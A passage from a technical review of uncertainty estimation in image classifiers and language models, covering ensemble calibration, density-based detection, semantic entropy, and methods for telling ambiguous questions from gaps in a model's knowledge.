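Running the classifier again without the context shows more directly what the context contributed. The next table shows this for the invented mouse photographs from the first section and adds one of a blurred mouse on the bathtub.

| Photograph | Object alone | Object and scene |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred, on the desk | mouse 50%, soap 50% | mouse, 95% |
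| Sharp, on the desk | mouse, 98% | mouse, 99.9% |
| Sharp, on the bathtub | mouse, 98% | soap, 95% |
| Blurred, on the bathtub | mouse 50%, soap 50% | soap, 99.9% |

The classifier has 95% confidence in its answers for both the blurred mouse on the desk and the sharp mouse on the bathtub, but a second prediction, made from the object alone, distinguishes the two cases. Without the background, the classifier is uncertain about the blurred mouse, so the desk may have resolved a real ambiguity, but it confidently predicts "mouse" for the sharp one, so the bathroom changed the answer. CRTNet, described earlier, already computes a prediction from the object alone, but averages it with the prediction that uses context, which hides the conflict.

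A conflict between the scene and the object is a reason to check the classifier's answer, although the scene is sometimes right, as it would be for a novelty soap shaped like a computer mouse. The comparison shows that the 95% confidence depends entirely on the scene evidence outweighing the object evidence.

The classifier can also be wrong in cases without a conflict. The blurred mouse on the bathtub looks like a resolved ambiguity, just like the one on the desk, but the classifier labels it "soap". That may be a reasonable guess, but whether 99.9% confidence is reasonable depends on how often blurred ovals on bathtubs are soap. This can't be determined from the two predictions. It could be estimated from labelled examples, as long as soap and mice continue to appear in the same places.

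An uncertain prediction for the object alone can also come from the network's lack of knowledge, even when the object is unambiguous. The network may have relied on backgrounds so heavily that it never learned what a duck looks like. It would then assign "duck" a probability of about 50% when shown the duck alone, and adding the forest would appear to resolve an ambiguity that exists only for this network.

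*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) suggests that this problem may be limited, at least on Waterbirds. Networks that, like those described earlier, did badly on mismatched backgrounds did much better when the background was removed. They had learned the relevant features almost as well as networks trained without the misleading correlation. All of these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so the result may not apply to networks trained from scratch.

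Running the whole ensemble on the isolated object is a partial check. If every member gives it 50%, the object is more likely to be ambiguous. If the members give confident, conflicting answers, they probably lack the knowledge to recognize it.

Removing the context also changes the input in other ways. A bird on a plain grey rectangle is unlike anything in an ordinary training set, so the grey may cause a wrong answer. A tight crop enlarges the object and can make it blurry, while a mask that follows the outline leaves the shape visible even if the bird is unrecognizable. Filling in the background with an image generator adds a new context. The same edit can affect two models in opposite ways, as with the two vision-language models mentioned earlier. Training a separate classifier on crops avoids some of these problems, but the second prediction comes from a different network and may not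 reflect what the first one learned about the object.

### Distance from the training data

*Density-based methods* look for inputs that are unlike the training data. They use the list of numbers, or features, that a network computes for each image just before its final layer. The *Mahalanobis* method fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class. For a new image with features $h$, it computes the distance to the nearest class centre $\mu_k$, adjusted for how much the features normally vary:

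$$d(h)=\min_k\sqrt{(h-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_k)}$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. A large distance means the image is unfamiliar. A related method, DUQ, learns the class centres during training. Another, DDU, restricts how much each layer can stretch its input, so that the network is less likely to map an unusual image to the same features as an ordinary one.

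These methods can miss a familiar object on a familiar background when only the combination is new. Suppose a network summarizes each photograph with two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background. Waterbirds on water cluster around (1, 4) and landbirds on land around (−1, −4), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A duck in a forest would be at (1, −4), only two standard deviations from the landbird centre. About 14% of ordinary landbird photographs are at least that far away, so the duck would not stand out.

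If the network represented the birds more strongly, with centres at (4, 4) and (−4, −4), the duck would be at (4, −4), eight standard deviations from both centres and easy to detect. A density-based method can catch an unusual combination, but it needs features that represent both the object and the background well, which networks that rely mostly on the background are the least likely to have.

Standard tests do not cover this situation. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet by how well they distinguished ordinary photographs from versions with noise, blur and similar damage. The Mahalanobis method did best, probably because its settings had been tuned on the same kinds of damage at the same severity. Its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity. DDU uses a similar measure of density but came last, with an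 AUROC of 0.675.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not reliably detect errors. For example, a cow on a beach is unusual whether the network answers "cow" or "bulldog". In the same benchmark, the Mahalanobis method was poor at separating right from wrong answers on ordinary photographs.

### Calibrating the two parts separately

Ensembles also need calibration. The usual method is to average the members' predictions and apply temperature scaling to the result, which raises or lowers all uncertainty together. It cannot correct both errors in an ensemble that is too uncertain about ambiguous inputs and too confident about unfamiliar ones, because a higher temperature adds to the excess uncertainty and a lower one adds to the overconfidence.

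*JUCAL*, published in February 2026, uses two constants. Let $f_m$ be the logits of member $m$ and $\bar f$ the average logits of the ensemble. The corrected prediction is

$$\bar p=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar f+c_2\,(f_m-\bar f)}{c_1}\right)$$

The constant $c_1$ is an ordinary temperature applied to each member before averaging, and it mainly changes the aleatoric part. The constant $c_2$ multiplies each member's distance from the average logits, so values above 1 increase disagreement and values below 1 reduce it. The method tries many pairs of constants and keeps the pair with the lowest cross-entropy on labelled validation data.

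The example below has two members and two classes, with $c_1=1$ and $c_2=3$. Both ensembles start with the same average log-odds of 4.6 for "mouse".

| Members' log-odds | Confidence before | Log-odds after | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 and 4.6 | 99% | 4.6 and 4.6 | 99% |
| 6.6 and 2.6 | 96.5% | 10.6 and −1.4 | 60% |

Tripling the disagreement turns a mild difference between the members into a conflict but does not change the unanimous prediction. Temperature scaling of the averaged prediction could not do this, because lowering 96.5% to 60% would also lower the 99% sharply.

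In tests on six text classification tasks, each with a full and a reduced training set, *JUCAL* lowered cross-entropy by up to 15% and shrank prediction sets by up to 20% compared with the best existing calibration methods. Five-member ensembles calibrated with the two constants often did better than 50-member ensembles calibrated with a single temperature. The uncertainty estimates also responded to more training data roughly as expected. The epistemic part of the 50-member ensembles' uncertainty shrank on all six tasks, while the aleatoric part usually showed no consistent decline.

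When all the members rely on the same cue and agree, $c_2$ cannot lower confidence in their prediction because it multiplies a disagreement of zero, as in the unanimous row. Only $c_1$ could, but it would also lower confidence in every correct unanimous prediction. As with temperature scaling, the fitted constants also depend on the mix of images in the validation set.

### Do the two estimates measure different things?

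*JUCAL* adjusts two quantities, which is useful only if they carry different information. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 12 methods that produce a range of predictions for each input, including deep ensembles. They ranked the ImageNet images by estimated aleatoric uncertainty and by estimated epistemic uncertainty. For every method, the two rankings had a correlation between 0.78 and 0.99, so the second estimate added little information.

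Some correlation between estimates of ambiguity and lack of knowledge is legitimate, because ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet and a network has less opportunity to learn about them. The researchers estimated that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found that the Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty of an ordinary network were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.15. The Mahalanobis distance was good at detecting damaged images but had no relation to disagreement among human annotators, which the network's uncertainty did reflect. This suggested combining two specialized measures instead of splitting one into two parts.

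In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about ensembles. They trained networks to outline lung nodules, tumours and parts of the eye in medical images that four or five experts had each annotated. They combined four ways of modelling aleatoric uncertainty with five ways of modelling epistemic uncertainty, giving 19 workable combinations. They tested whether epistemic uncertainty was better at detecting images from another camera or with added noise, and whether aleatoric uncertainty was better at predicting where the experts disagreed, rather than measuring the correlation between the two. This was true for most models and tasks, and an ensemble of five ordinary networks did best overall.

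However, in every model with an epistemic component, the epistemic estimates averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric estimates, even on unfamiliar images, so total uncertainty was almost the same as aleatoric uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues tried multiplying the epistemic part by a constant before adding the two, but this did not help. *JUCAL* had more success with a similar idea, but it rescales the ensemble members' logits before computing probabilities and uses labelled data to choose its two constants. The tasks also differ, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

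Other researchers train a separate part of the network for each kind of uncertainty. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) puts two small modules on top of a frozen text network. One learns to predict how much human annotators disagree about a text, and the other the size of the classifier's error. The modules share no trainable weights. The table compares them with deep ensembles on three text datasets. Each cell gives the rank correlation for the ensemble, then for the modules.

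| Dataset | Between the two estimates | Aleatoric estimate and annotator disagreement | Epistemic estimate and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | 0.79, 0.05 | 0.41, 0.74 | 0.28, 0.35 |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 0.80, 0.06 | 0.34, 0.68 | 0.26, 0.33 |
| Emotions (GoEmotions) | 0.80, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.68 | 0.26, 0.33 |

Training included a penalty for correlation between the two estimates, which makes the drop in the first column less impressive. Without that penalty, the correlation in tests on the restaurant reviews was between 0.12 and 0.23, still far below the ensemble's. Low correlation is also weak evidence on its own, since two sets of random numbers would have it too. The second column is better evidence that the aleatoric estimate is informative, although the module had trained on annotators' votes and the ensemble had not. The epistemic estimate improved only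 modestly.

A related design uses disagreement between several small modules as the epistemic estimate and trains only the aleatoric estimate on annotators' votes. On the restaurant reviews, *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations for annotator disagreement close to those in the table, but a correlation of only 0.25 between the epistemic estimate and errors. With the smallest text network, the design was also about 3 points less accurate than a deep ensemble.

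These designs could reveal an ambiguous text or image more reliably than an ensemble if several people have labelled the training examples, but they still have the problem of the shared cue. A module trained to predict the classifier's errors on birds against their usual backgrounds will predict a small error for the duck in the forest, because the classifier was right about nearly every forest bird in the training data.

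For some uses, separating the two kinds of uncertainty may not matter much. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on three common tasks. When the classifier could decline to label the ImageNet images with the most uncertain predictions, a single ordinary network was highly competitive with the ensembles. Ensembles were clearly better at detecting images very different from the training data, such as close-ups of textures. In active learning, where the model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next, total uncertainty was at least as useful as the epistemic part, which in theory should have been the better guide. None of the three tasks involved familiar objects in misleading scenes.

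### Objections to the split itself

Wimmer and colleagues argued that mutual information is a questionable measure of ignorance even when it is estimated perfectly. For example, one person might know nothing about a coin and consider every possible bias equally likely, while another is certain that the coin always lands on the same side but does not know which. Both give heads a probability of 50%, so the total entropy is 1 bit for each. For the person who knows nothing, 0.72 bits count as aleatoric and 0.28 bits, the mutual information, count as epistemic. For the other, the full bit is epistemic. The measured ignorance is therefore lower for the person who knows less about the coin.

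Their other objection is that a model's estimate of ambiguity depends on its knowledge. The four members that gave "mouse" 99%, 99%, 1% and 1% have an average entropy of 0.08 bits, which suggests that the object is almost unambiguous. But if the picture fits a mouse and a bar of soap equally well, the true aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit, and every member is overconfident. The formula would then attribute nearly all of the uncertainty to a lack of knowledge, although no amount of knowledge could settle the answer. With two classes, the parts cannot add up to more than 1 bit, so overestimating one limits how large the other can be.

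The digit experiment partly answers the first objection. Without a cue, the members' uncertainty about the zeros was spread out, like that of a person who considers every bias possible. With a strong colour cue, the members made confident but contradictory predictions, like people who each commit to a different side of the coin. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann conclude that both forms of ignorance are real and arise in different situations. A low score therefore does not rule out ignorance, since the zeros were equally unfamiliar to both ensembles but the scores were far higher for the one trained with the cue.

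*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the usual measure of it. In one example, all training data come from a place where the answers are random, with "yes" and "no" equally likely. The model must predict answers in another place, where a hidden rule makes "yes" correct either 90% or 10% of the time. The data contain no information about the rule, so the best prediction is 50%. This leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, of which 0.53 bits come from not knowing the rule and 0.47 from the remaining randomness. The usual measure counts the 0.53 bits as epistemic, but they don't fit the usual definition because no amount of data from the first place would reduce them.

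An ensemble of eight small networks failed to detect this uncertainty. Early in training, its mutual information was 0.33 bits. By the end, every member had learned to predict 50%, and mutual information had fallen to about 0.0005 bits, although the true value was still 0.53 bits. The top row of the ensemble table therefore makes all the uncertainty look aleatoric. A calibration test would not reveal the mistake, because 50% is the right probability given the information available to the networks.

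Disagreement can also be too large. The same paper analyses linear models with more weights than training examples, so many different solutions fit the data perfectly. The ensemble's disagreement then depends on how widely the random starting weights were spread. Doubling that spread quadruples the variance of the predictions, even though the data and the true uncertainty stay the same. Real ensembles of image classifiers probably fall between this case and the one where disagreement vanishes.

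One could object that most researchers don't take the definition so literally, and would say that *some* data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, not necessarily more of the same. The paper accepts this but points out that many systems are built on the literal version. An active learning system that finds high epistemic uncertainty usually requests more labels from the same collection of images, which would not help a classifier trained on Waterbirds-100.

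## Separating ambiguous questions from unknown answers in language models

Training several large language models just to compare them is expensive, so most methods for language models instead ask one model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. If the answers differ, the model may not know the answer, or the question may have several valid ones. If they agree, the question may still lack a necessary detail that the model fills in the same way every time.

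### Semantic entropy

Two answers can mean the same thing in different words, so counting distinct strings would overstate the disagreement. *Semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures the spread over meanings instead:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually between 5 and 30, with some randomness.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" do in reply to a question about the capital of France. A smaller network trained to judge whether one text follows from another makes the comparisons.
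3. Give each group a probability and compute the entropy over the groups.

The simplest estimate of a group's probability is its share of the answers. Some versions weight each answer by the probability the model assigned to its wording.

The next table applies the simple version to ten invented answers per question.

| Question | Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
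| Which hormone is lacking in type 1 diabetes? (model knows) | insulin 10 | 0 bits | answer |
| The same question (model doesn't know) | insulin 4, cortisol 3, dopamine 3 | 1.57 bits | look it up |
| Name one component of the fire triangle. | heat 4, fuel 3, oxygen 3 | 1.57 bits | answer |
| Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*? | Scarlett Johansson 10 | 0 bits | ask which film |

All ten answers about the fire triangle are correct, but they have the same entropy as the guesses about the hormone. The question about the snake gets the lowest possible score. Johansson voiced the snake in the 2016 film and Sterling Holloway in the 1967 one, so all ten answers would be wrong for a user who meant the older film.

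### Why one right answer matters

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, a paper first released in November 2025, explain mathematically why entropy is a good guide to error on questions like the first and a poor one on questions like the third. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities for the possible answers and $p^*$ the true ones. The total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between them, which splits into two terms:

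$$\mathrm{CE}(p^*,p)=H(p^*)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p)$$

The first term is the ambiguity of the question. The second is the model's error, or how far its probabilities are from the true ones. If only one answer $y^*$ is right, the first term is zero and the error is $-\log_2 p(y^*)$.

When a question has only one right answer, high entropy guarantees a large error. A model that splits its probability 40/30/30 among three answers assigns at most 40% to the right one, so its error is at least 1.32 bits.

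Low entropy comes with a weaker guarantee. Suppose a model puts 99% on one answer. Its error is about 0.01 bits if that answer is right and at least 6.6 bits if it is wrong. Errors that large cannot be common in a model with a low average error. If the average is 0.5 bits, the model can be confidently wrong on at most 7.5% of all questions, because 7.5% of 6.6 bits is about 0.5 bits. If the model is this confident on 80% of questions, at most 9.4% of its confident answers are wrong.

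The same reasoning applies to disagreement between several models. Mutual information, which measures this disagreement in classifier ensembles, can't exceed the entropy of the models' average prediction. When a question has one right answer, strong disagreement therefore also guarantees a large error.

Neither guarantee holds when several answers are valid. A 40/30/30 split over heat, fuel and oxygen may match the true probabilities exactly, making the error zero. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any prediction over $K$ answers, one possible set of true probabilities makes the error zero and another makes it at least $\log_2 K$, which is 1.58 bits for three answers. No formula that uses only the model's probabilities can determine which set is correct. Adding more models doesn't help. If one model assigns all its probability to heat, another to fuel and a third to oxygen, their disagreement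 is as large as it can be, yet their average prediction may match the true probabilities exactly.

### Tests on questions with several answers

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed true probabilities for ambiguous questions. They took two existing question sets and counted how often each valid answer appeared in English Wikipedia alongside the question's key words. They also checked that the passage stated the fact. For the fire triangle, they found heat 31 times, fuel 32 times and oxygen 25 times, or 35%, 36% and 29%. The new datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, contain 468 and 2,553 questions. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, whose questions are supposed to have one right answer.

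The table shows how well semantic entropy ranked questions by error. Each score is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher entropy also has the larger error, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The instruct versions have further training to follow instructions. The last two rows use disagreement among the three models instead of semantic entropy.

| Model | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
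|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, instruct | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3-12B, instruct | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B, instruct | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Disagreement, three base models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Disagreement, three instruct models | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

AmbigQA\* had the higher scores mainly because many of its questions have one dominant answer. On the most ambiguous questions, the relationship reversed, and higher entropy went with smaller errors.

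These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but larger ones may do worse on ambiguous questions. Across four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. A small model's answers vary mostly when it has not learned the correct one, whereas a large model's answers may vary because it has learned several valid ones.

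However, the near-chance scores depend heavily on how error is defined. Suppose a model always names oxygen when asked for one component of the fire triangle. Every answer is correct, but by the Wikipedia counts, oxygen should come up only 29% of the time. The published procedure, which assigns 1% to answers the model never gave, counts this as an error of about 3 bits. A model that gave the right hormone a probability of only 11% would have the same error. Most users would not care how often a model names heat. Instruct models gave a single answer to most questions, even ambiguous ones, so cases like this must have been common.

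### The same question in three versions

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses a more practical definition, in which any valid answer is correct. Its questions come in 539 matched sets of three. GPT-5 started from questions with several answers and wrote one version with a single answer and another that asks for any one of the answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." It then made a third version by removing a necessary detail from the single-answer question. For example, a question about the first club to win three named European cups might refer only to "all three of those tournaments". People checked every question and had to edit 218 of the 592 drafts of the third version, because GPT-5 tended to remove too much or too little.

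For the questions with a missing detail, a response counted as correct only if the model pointed out the problem or asked for clarification. Five models did so in 23 of 2,695 responses. The prompt's instruction to provide only the answer probably discouraged clarifying questions, although Su and Cardie also found such questions to be rare.

The researchers scored 16 measures of uncertainty by their *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR). It shows how much accuracy improves when a system withholds its most uncertain answers first. One plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as the share withheld grows from 0 to 75%, and takes the area $A$ under the curve:

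$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{method}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

The PRR is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Suppose four answers, from most to least uncertain, are wrong, right, wrong and right. With none, one, two and three of the most uncertain answers withheld, the accuracy of the rest is 50%, 67%, 50% and 100%, an average of 67%. A perfect ranking would withhold both wrong answers first and average 79%, while a random one would average 50%. With these averages in place of areas, the PRR is (66.7 − 50)/(79.2 − 50), or about 0.57.

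The third column of scores in the table below combines the single-answer questions with those that lack a detail. Stated confidence is the probability the model gave that its own answer was correct when shown that answer again.

| Measure and model | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer or missing detail | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, average of five models | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
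| Semantic entropy, GPT-4.1 | 0.454 | 0.252 | 0.389 | 0.375 |
| Stated confidence, average of five models | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Stated confidence, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.764 | 0.076 | 0.530 | 0.347 |
| Stated confidence, GPT-4.1 | 0.855 | 0.295 | 0.305 | 0.320 |
| Stated confidence, GPT-5.4 | 0.625 | 0.475 | 0.577 | 0.542 |
| Stated confidence, GPT-5.6 | 0.478 | 0.209 | 0.387 | 0.422 |
| Number of meaning groups, GPT-5.4 | 0.441 | 0.182 | 0.355 | 0.280 |
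| Number of meaning groups, GPT-5.6 | 0.340 | −0.029 | 0.265 | 0.216 |

On average, all 16 measures did worse on both kinds of ambiguous question, but for opposite reasons. When $N$ answers are equally valid, each gets a probability of $1/N$, so a correct answer looks as uncertain as a guess. When a detail was missing, the models settled on one interpretation, and their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

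Two of the smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B, were partial exceptions. Several measures worked slightly better for them when a question had more than one valid answer. The researchers suggest that these models may have learned only one of the answers and repeat it.

Semantic entropy remains more useful here than in the tests by Tomov and colleagues. Its AUROC averages 0.79 on questions with a single answer and 0.72 on questions with several valid answers, but on the latter the two strongest of the five models reach only 0.65 and 0.62. These scores are also based on few errors. GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the 539 single-answer questions wrong, so its high AUROC of 0.855 for stated confidence depends on how those 28 answers ranked by confidence.

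The last four rows are for newer models that reason before answering and whose word probabilities aren't available. The researchers left out semantic entropy for these models, though the version that only counts answers would have worked. The closest substitute was the number of meaning groups, which did slightly worse than random for GPT-5.6 on questions with several valid answers. Stated confidence stayed far more reliable for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.6 did not improve on GPT-5.4. OpenAI has released newer models since.

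If a system could tell which questions were ambiguous, it could rely less on entropy for those. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, and weighted the two by the estimated chance that a question was ambiguous. Adding this kind of ambiguity information raised the PRR of some individual measures by more than 0.10. But the uncertainty scores themselves detect ambiguity poorly. On AmbigQA, a set of naturally occurring questions, semantic entropy separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also report that about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a supposedly unambiguous benchmark, are ambiguous.

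### Adding the missing detail

The probabilities for a single question don't show whether the uncertainty comes from ambiguity or missing knowledge, so several methods change the question and check whether the uncertainty changes. The simplest method clarifies the question. This should reduce the uncertainty if it came from a missing detail, but won't help if the model lacks the knowledge.

In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) collected ten answers per question from Llama3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, then had another model diagnose why the answers disagreed. For example, when the models were asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers named Robert Borden and others Arthur Meighen, because Borden served until July of that year and Meighen then took over. After clarification, uncertainty fell sharply on questions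 diagnosed as ambiguous and barely changed on those where the diagnosis was a lack of knowledge.

However, Nan and colleagues examined only questions whose answers already differed. The question about the snake would not have reached the second model, because ten identical answers have zero entropy, which cannot fall.

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) avoids this problem by generating several clarifications of the question and comparing the model's answers to them. It splits entropy the same way as for classifier ensembles, but uses clarifications in place of networks, which swaps the meanings of the two parts. Disagreement between the answers to different clarifications measures ambiguity, and the average entropy after clarification measures lack of knowledge. If the model answers "Holloway" for the 1967 film and "Johansson"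 for the 2016 one, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and the prediction for each clarified question has none. The whole bit therefore counts as ambiguity, even though the model gave ten identical answers to the original question.

The method can misjudge questions that allow several valid answers. Suppose the clarifications of the fire triangle question only make the wording more precise. The model still varies its answer between heat, fuel and oxygen, and the method counts the remaining 1.57 bits as lack of knowledge. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) instead divides uncertainty into three parts: what a clarification would settle, what the model has not learned, and what remains random. It also accounts for uncertainty in the model's parameters, which the earlier method ignores by using a single fixed model. If a clarification would settle much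 of the uncertainty, the system should ask the user for one before answering.

### CircleClar, step by step

A clarification is only useful if the model can answer it. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, therefore distinguish the ambiguity of a question from the part of it that a particular model can resolve. A model that knows both *Jungle Book* films has two answers to choose from, while one that knows only the 2016 film has one. Their algorithm, CircleClar, estimates the set of valid answers that a model knows:

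1. Ask the model six times to list every plausible answer, and merge the lists.
2. For each answer on the merged list, have the model write a clarified question to which that answer would be the only correct reply. The question must not give the answer away.
3. Ask the model each clarified question ten times.
4. Keep an answer if it is the most common reply to its own clarified question and makes up at least 60% of the replies.

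The number of answers left determines what the system should do. It declines to answer if there are none, answers if there is one, and asks for clarification if there are two or more. An invented run on the snake question might look like this:

| Listed answer | Clarified question | Ten replies | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling Holloway | Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film? | Holloway 9, other 1 | yes |
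| Scarlett Johansson | Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film? | Johansson 10 | yes |
| Bill Murray | Who voiced the snake in the 2016 comedy adventure? | Johansson 10 | no |

Murray voiced the bear in the 2016 film. No accurate question about the snake has him as its answer, so his name fails the check. Two answers remain, so the system should ask which film the user means. With three listed answers, the procedure takes 39 calls to the model, plus further calls to group the replies by meaning.

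Tang and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 hand-checked ambiguous questions. The table compares the algorithm with the earlier clarification method, which they adapted to return a set of answers. Precision is the percentage of returned answers that belong to the correct set for that model, and recall is the percentage of the correct set that the method returned.

| Model | Earlier method: precision | Recall | CircleClar: precision | Recall |
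|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 39.8 | 83.6 | 63.5 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.6 | 74.7 | 72.8 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5 | 84.8 | 80.9 | 67.6 |

The check removes many false answers from the smaller models' lists. With GPT-5.5, which makes fewer mistakes to begin with, the earlier method found more answers with nearly the same precision. Asking GPT-5.5 once for a list gave a precision of 79.2% and a recall of 68.6%, which is about as good as CircleClar and costs a small fraction as much. Across all the tests, including database queries and a larger set of questions, CircleClar recovered the answers best in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. It was also the best in most settings at choosing whether to answer, ask or decline.

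Tang and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The method misses any answer that isn't on the list, even if the model could have given it in reply to a clarified question. A false belief can survive the check if the model repeats it every time. The method also ignores interpretations that the model recognizes but can't answer. For example, a model that knows of the 1967 film but not its cast has only one answer, "Johansson", and should give it according to the rule, even though asking the user for clarification would be better for them.

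The rule may also lead to needless questions. Heat, fuel and oxygen would probably all pass the check, since one can write a question that only "oxygen" answers, such as "Which component of the fire triangle is a gas?" CircleClar would then ask which component the user meant, although any of them would do. Detecting several answers is not enough to decide whether the user needs to choose between them.

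### Small changes to the wording

In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, published in the same month as CircleClar, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to letting a language model rewrite the question at all. A model has to interpret "When did the team win the championship?" to rephrase it, and may write a question about one particular team, which removes the ambiguity before anyone has measured it.

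One way to detect an ambiguous question is to make small changes to it with fixed rules. A rule might replace a word with a dictionary synonym, turn "who's" into "who is", put "Hey, so" in front of the question, or change "when" to "at what time". Applying these rules doesn't require understanding the question. The model answers the original and all the variants, and a detector measures how much the pooled answers disagree. The changes should make little difference if the question is clear, but they may push the model towards different interpretations if it is ambiguous.

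The table gives the AUROC for telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, first for semantic entropy and then for the rules. In the Qwen and Llama rows, the results for questions about images come from related vision-language models.

| Model | Conversations | AmbigQA with a passage | Images, unclear reference | Images, unclear focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.49, 0.62 | 0.49, 0.63 | 0.67, 0.76 | 0.48, 0.56 |
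| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56, 0.63 | 0.56, 0.50 | 0.66, 0.75 | 0.53, 0.60 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.51, 0.65 | 0.56, 0.52 | 0.59, 0.79 | 0.51, 0.59 |

The rules usually helped, though most scores are still too low for practical use. For two models, the rules did worse than semantic entropy on AmbigQA, where each question came with a Wikipedia passage. Chen and colleagues suggest that the passage gave the model enough evidence to commit to one interpretation whatever the wording. This agrees with the finding that models ask fewer clarifying questions when given retrieved text.

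One experiment on images supported the objection. Paraphrasing by a language model lowered measured uncertainty on ambiguous questions below its level without rewording, and AUROC fell to 0.637, compared with 0.708 for a variant of the method that alters only the most influential words.

The rule-based detector did best with Gemma on questions with an unclear reference, but even there it missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones. Nearly all the missed questions referred to something that could have been one of several objects in the picture, and for 69 of them the model gave at most two different answers across all the variants. Of the clear questions it flagged, 22 asked the model to count something. Counting is hard for these models, so the unstable answers probably came from poor perception.

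The detector's output improved answers on clear questions too. When Qwen3-4B answered again after seeing the variants that had changed its answers, its accuracy on AmbigQA rose from 12% to 27% on ambiguous questions and from 16% to 34% on clear ones. The method evidently detects unstable answers in general, and ambiguity is one cause of them.

### Errors that repeat

All these methods depend on answers varying between samples, clarifications or wordings, so they treat a wrong answer as reliable if the model gives it every time. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) make this criticism more generally in *Position*, where they argue that most uncertainty methods for language models, including semantic entropy, merely cluster a model's outputs. A tight cluster shows that the model is consistent, which is no evidence that it is right.

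They also found that the methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. For a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, they took the 10% of science questions with the highest semantic entropy and the 10% where the model was least likely to call its own answer true. Of all the questions on the two lists, only 8% were on both.

There is good evidence that stable errors are common on some kinds of question. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Average entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. The AUROC was only 0.58, probably because the model had learned the misconceptions from people who state them confidently. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined confident errors in models trained to follow instructions. In 68.4% of cases, ten further samples repeated the same invented name.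 Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for the base models and 0.51 for the instruction-trained ones.

That last figure is much lower than the 0.73 to 0.84 that Tomov and colleagues found for instruct models on TriviaQA. The choice of questions may explain the gap, since the confident errors in *The Alignment Paradox* occurred mostly on obscure subjects. The earlier guarantee for low entropy also weakens on such subjects, because it limits confident errors only if the model's average error is small.

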